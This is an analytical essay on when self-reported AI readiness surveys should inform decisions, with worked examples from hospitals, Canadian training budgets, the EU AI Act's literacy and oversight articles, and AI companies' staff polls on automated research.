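| Decisive | Acts on it without further evidence | Most staff fear losing their jobs to a new AI tool, so the employer explains its plans for jobs before the launch |
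| Supporting | Combines it with evidence of another kind | Staff in one region report little access to AI tools, and purchasing records agree |
| Prompt to investigate | Collects better evidence before acting | Half of a ward's nurses distrust a tool, so the hospital checks the tool |
| None | Decides as if the survey did not exist | A doctor rates herself "advanced" and asks to supervise an AI tool |

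The grade applies to one use of a survey, so the same questionnaire can be decisive for one decision and worthless for another.

There are good reasons to use self-reports, and METR gives many of them, even though its trial of developers exposed some of the worst errors in self-reports. Surveys are cheap, cover many people and are easy to run inside a company. The alternatives also have weaknesses. Benchmarks are easy to repeat but may overstate how useful a tool is in ordinary work. Randomised trials are expensive, and they will cost more as people take longer to do tasks without AI. Data on how people use a released product are plentiful but hard to interpret, because the users chose to use it. Some things can only be measured by asking people, such as whether a nurse is afraid that AI will replace her.

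These are all reasons to ask practitioners, but how much weight a policy should give their answers depends mostly on how serious a mistake would be.

### When an answer can change a decision

Suppose a hospital must decide whether to approve a member of staff for a task, and the chance that she is competent is p. Let L be the cost of approving someone who is not competent and M the cost of refusing someone who is. Approving her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and refusing her has an expected cost of p × M. Approval is the better choice when

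p > L / (L + M)

In the earlier example of an invented workforce of 2,000, 31% of the staff who said they were ready were competent, compared with 16% of those who said they were not ready. The table applies the rule to three tasks, using invented costs.

| Task | Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a wrong refusal | Chance of competence needed | Says she is ready (31%) | Says she is not (16%) |
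|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a demonstration of a new tool | One-tenth | 9% | Approve | Approve |
| Drafting internal emails with a chatbot | One-quarter | 20% | Approve | Refuse |
| Overseeing software that outlines tumours | 20 times | 95% | Refuse | Refuse |

Her answer changes the hospital's decision only for the emails. The survey therefore deserves no weight for the other two tasks, even though staff who say they are ready are twice as likely to be competent as those who say they are not. These self-reports can change a decision only when the required chance of competence is between 16% and 31%. A good test separates competent from incompetent staff more sharply, so it can change far more decisions.

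Nobody knows exactly how bad each error is, but a rough ratio is often enough. A hospital unsure whether a missed tumour is 20 or 200 times as bad as an underused radiographer will reach the same answer either way.

### Dividing a training budget

In June 2026 the Canadian government published *AI for All*, a national strategy that promises free AI training for everyone in Canada and aims to have 60% of businesses using AI by 2034. Das and colleagues report that 12.2% of businesses said they used AI in mid-2025, and that almost half of the workers who used AI tools at work had received no formal training. People can usually say whether they have taken a course, so the training figure is fair evidence that training is scarce. It doesn't show which workers lack skill, since some untrained workers may have taught themselves well.

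A ministry dividing such a budget is likely to infer that the places with the least confident staff need the most money. Suppose it has $10 million for two regions with equal numbers of staff. In the north 25% of staff are competent, and in the south 45% are. In both regions, 75% of competent staff and 55% of the others say they are ready, so 40% of northern staff and 36% of southern staff say they are not ready. Dividing the money in proportion to those shares gives the north $5.3 million, whereas dividing it in proportion to the shares who are not competent would give the north $5.8 million.

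The error grows if equally competent people answer differently in the two regions. If southerners are more modest, so that only 65% of the competent and 40% of the others say they are ready, almost 49% of southerners will say they are not. The north then gets $4.5 million, about $1.3 million too little, and the south gets the larger share even though it is better prepared.

The next budget can correct a mistake in either direction, though by then some people will have sat through a course they didn't need and others will have waited a year for one they did. Self-ratings should therefore have supporting weight here, alongside data on which occupations use AI and which regions already have courses. Still, the ministry should pay for a test, because $1.3 million is at stake and testing 400 people in each region would take about 530 hours of staff time, or $27,000 at $50 an hour, plus the cost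 of writing the test.

Self-ratings can also help decide who gets a limited number of training places. If the invented workforce of 2,000 has 800 places on a course, giving them to the 800 people who say they are not ready reaches 675 who need the course, compared with about 600 if the employer drew names at random. The gain is modest, but the employer already has the data, and a wrong choice does little harm.

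When a course is open to everyone, people decide whether to attend based on their opinions of themselves, even without a survey. A ministry that measures need by counting sign-ups will miss adults who overrate their skill and people who assume that a course on AI isn't meant for them.

Consultations have the same weakness, because people choose whether to take part. More than 11,000 Canadians did so for the national strategy. To explore how everyone else might react, Das and colleagues built 3,200 AI agents from the records of real adults in the OECD's skills survey and had them rate 20 of the strategy's policies. The agents' ratings of support were in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time, but their ratings of personal benefit were there only 56.4% of the time. For agents modelled on adults who had never used a digital device, the figure for personal benefit was 12.3%.

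A language model produced these ratings, so the researchers do not treat them as estimates of Canadian opinion, and a ministry shouldn't either. The ratings are a reason to investigate. The ministry could telephone or visit adults who rarely go online and ask whether the training would be useful to them, which would cost little compared with a national programme.

Those conversations would also produce the self-reports that deserve the most weight in this case. People know whether they can spare an afternoon or afford the bus fare, and whether they would be embarrassed to ask basic questions in front of younger colleagues. If most teachers in a survey say they can't attend training during term, the ministry has enough evidence to move the course. Teachers' reports of what they need to learn are less reliable, as with the British doctors who overlooked most of their own gaps in palliative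 care.

### Meeting the EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* gives the original text, which required them to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. An employer could reasonably have read that as a duty to reach some level of literacy and looked for a survey to show that it had.

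The EU has since rewritten the article. Under the new text, given in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance *AI literacy*, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". A new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The measures must still take account of what staff already know, how the organisation will use the AI, and the people it will use it on.

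The change came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed the duty and left governments to encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted in March 2026 on keeping a duty to "support" literacy, and the final text follows its wording closely. Another law firm, A&O Shearman (2026), calls the final duty an "obligation of means", a duty to make a suitable effort rather than to achieve a particular outcome.

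A company can't prove compliance by reporting that 85% of its staff feel confident with AI, because confidence isn't literacy and the article is about what the company did. A readiness survey therefore deserves no weight for that purpose. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It does not require certificates, standard courses or an AI officer.

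Misplaced confidence can still have serious consequences. The regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A firm that skipped training because its staff rated themselves highly would have little evidence to defend itself in court. By contrast, training people who already know the material wastes only a few hours of each person's time.

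A survey is more useful for planning, where the regulator must first establish who uses which AI systems, and for what. Employers' logs miss personal accounts, so asking staff may be the only practical way to learn, for example, that a payroll team pastes salaries into a free chatbot. Reported use deserves supporting weight here, provided that staff aren't punished for honest answers. Some will still hide what they do, so an employer should treat the list of tools as a minimum.

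The regulator also advises organisations to evaluate whether their measures met their objectives. Organisations usually do this with course feedback forms, but those ratings reflect satisfaction more closely than learning, so at most they are a reason to investigate further.

Lawmakers relied on self-reports too. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the softer duty partly by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. Firms know best how many hours they spend on compliance, so their accounts deserve supporting weight on that question, with some allowance for their interest in a lighter duty. Their opinions on whether a stricter duty would have made staff more competent deserve much less weight.

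### Choosing who oversees AI in a clinic

Article 26(2) of the same law is much stricter about individuals. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU, a website on AI liability, describes Article 4 as the foundation for meeting this duty, but Article 4 has been a weaker foundation since the amendment. A hospital could now satisfy it by offering suitable courses and still breach Article 26(2) by appointing an overseer who had learned nothing from them.

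The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals have to choose overseers long before then, because many already use these tools. Malone and colleagues describe how radiotherapy staff, who used to outline organs and tumours by hand on each slice of a scan, now often check outlines drawn by software. To do that well, staff need to know anatomy and recognise when a patient is unlike those whose scans trained the software.

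One tempting shortcut is to appoint people who rate their own AI knowledge highly. Others are to appoint senior staff, members of the most technical profession, or people with a certificate. Test results for 475 physicists, oncologists and radiation therapists provide evidence on all four.

Seniority, as noted earlier, was no guide. Profession was a better one, but the groups were far from uniform:

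| Profession | Bottom quarter scored at or below | Median score | Top quarter scored at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical physicists | 59% | 73% | 86% |
| Radiation oncologists | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Radiation therapists | 14% | 41% | 56% |

A hospital that appointed only physicists would include some who knew less about AI than the best oncologists.

Certificates add less evidence of readiness than they seem to. The 37 people with a formal certificate or degree in AI scored no better than the 87 who had attended workshops, and the researchers conclude that workshops are as effective for learning quickly. The data can't show this, because people chose their own training and those who went to workshops may have known more beforehand.

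A high score on the test is not enough to qualify someone to supervise either. A panel of nine specialists cut 55 draft questions to 22 over three rounds of voting, which is a good way to remove unclear or irrelevant questions. But all the questions are multiple choice, and the study did not examine whether high scorers were better at spotting a badly drawn outline.

A missed error here could send radiation to healthy tissue, while turning away a competent colleague means extra work for the others until she passes an assessment. Because a missed error is so much worse, the hospital should give no weight to "I am ready" as a reason to appoint someone. It needs to give candidates a longer version of the checking task described earlier and review some of what they later sign.

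Even if a busy department can't test everyone, it can test volunteers, because it needs only a few overseers. It may find some of them through self-ratings, but it should also invite people who rate themselves modestly, since several of them did very well on the researchers' test.

Policy should treat a report of unreadiness differently from a report of readiness. If a therapist says she doesn't feel able to oversee a tool, her answer should be decisive until she has had training and passed a test, because excusing her does little harm and ignoring her could do a great deal. When many people in a department say the same, the hospital should investigate the tool as well as the staff, who may have noticed faults that nobody has reported.

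### Judging whether AI is speeding up an AI company's research

AI companies also ask their own staff to judge how ready AI is to do their work. If AI starts to do much of the research that produces better AI, it could advance faster than the safeguards that companies and governments have prepared. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for this risk that would trigger stricter obligations if crossed. The system cards it publishes with each new model have included staff surveys as part of the evidence.

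| Assessment | Evidence from the company's staff | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards | Surveys of fewer than 20 people | Tests on research tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | Poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service | Tests on research tasks, and examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The company's answers to a questionnaire, and one interview | 212 benchmark scores and a few of METR's own tasks |
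| METR on Anthropic as a whole, October 2026 | Staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Model performance, computing and staffing records |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher | A strong result on a model-training task |

#### Sixteen people and Opus 4.6

The survey for Opus 4.6 was the most important of these because the model scored close to the maximum on most of the automated tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which covered 16 employees, to conclude that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely.

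The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. A 45% chance is alarming for a risk this serious, so even 16 such answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

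Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, although five had at first answered differently. It had contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

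Following up only the worrying answers biases a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose three of the five employees who gave worrying answers had misread the question, and three of the other eleven had misread it in the opposite direction. Checking only the five would leave two worried employees, but checking all 16 would leave five. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, though it notes that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

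The form's wording leaned the same way. It opened with a statement that the form was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also argues that the question was too narrow, because AI could speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

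METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

#### Four times the output

The later poll of 130 people was large enough but asked about something harder to judge. According to The Decoder, the median employee estimated in March 2026 that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower and cites METR's research on developers who overestimated their gains. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may also have based their estimates on the tasks they do now, many of which they would not have attempted without AI.

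*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the best case for continuing to ask practitioners for self-reports. Redwood argues that a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders is among the best ways to measure how much AI speeds up a company's work, especially with models that outsiders can't use. Redwood criticises the 4x figure because Anthropic didn't make clear what the figure meant.

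That argument is right about access. When only a company's staff have used a model, their experience may be the earliest evidence available. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for very small chances, such as below 1%, or a way to enter any percentage. It also wants companies to state how long each respondent had used the model.

#### What the polls do now

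Staff polls now seem to play a smaller part in Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and improving at the expected rate, and cited METR's outside testing. In July it described Opus 5 as not close to substituting for its researchers. Neither summary mentions a poll. Staff still have to make those comparisons, so their opinions remain part of the evidence.

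The outside judgements also rely partly on what the company chooses to share. METR (2026) had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It cited the questionnaire, the interview and a task in which the model trains a small language model on a limited budget. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

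By the summer, the disagreement had become too fine for a poll to settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models of mid-July might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

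In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic still not counting the threshold as crossed in November, and calls such marginal judgements "a function of vibes". But METR's estimate depends heavily on method. Lorica notes that it falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

The poll's median answer is 4, which the company itself thinks is too high, so the poll can't be used to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. It deserves no weight in deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

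Self-reports can still work as an alarm. Missing a real acceleration could leave a company without safeguards it needs, while a false alarm leads to some extra evaluation and perhaps a delayed release. So if several researchers think a new model could replace a junior colleague, the company should investigate before doing anything else. If nobody thinks so, it should still run its other checks. The company also needs to ask enough people. If one in ten employees has a concern, a random sample of 16 will miss it about 19% of the time, but a random sample of 130 almost never will.

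### Who paid for the survey

Many readiness surveys come from organisations that benefit from particular answers. A company that sells AI courses benefits when staff say they feel unprepared. A company that sells AI software benefits when staff report saving hours, and it can also use their lack of confidence to sell support. Professional bodies and unions may want funding or a say in decisions.

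Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, recruiting them through internal channels and direct contact. They know the product well, so their descriptions of how they use it are worth reading. But their employer sells it, and they are unusually skilled at using it, so a hospital or a bank shouldn't expect the gains they report.

An AI company can also benefit from both high and low estimates of its model's effects. A large productivity gain helps to sell the model, while a small acceleration in research keeps the company below its safety threshold. Anthropic's fourfold output and its less than twofold acceleration measure different things, so anyone quoting either figure should check which one the decision depends on.

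Openness about a survey's method is a better guide to its reliability than the sponsor's motive, because knowing who paid doesn't show how far off a figure is, and a sponsor may report an unwelcome result honestly. Outsiders know about the leading wording in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic showed METR the questions and let it publish its criticism. A reasonable rule is to lower the weight by one grade when a sponsor with something to sell won't release its questionnaire, the number of people invited and the full set of answers. If a training company withheld these details, its finding that 70% of managers feel unprepared would be a reason to investigate, but not enough to support a budget. The easiest way to investigate is to ask one's own managers the same question.
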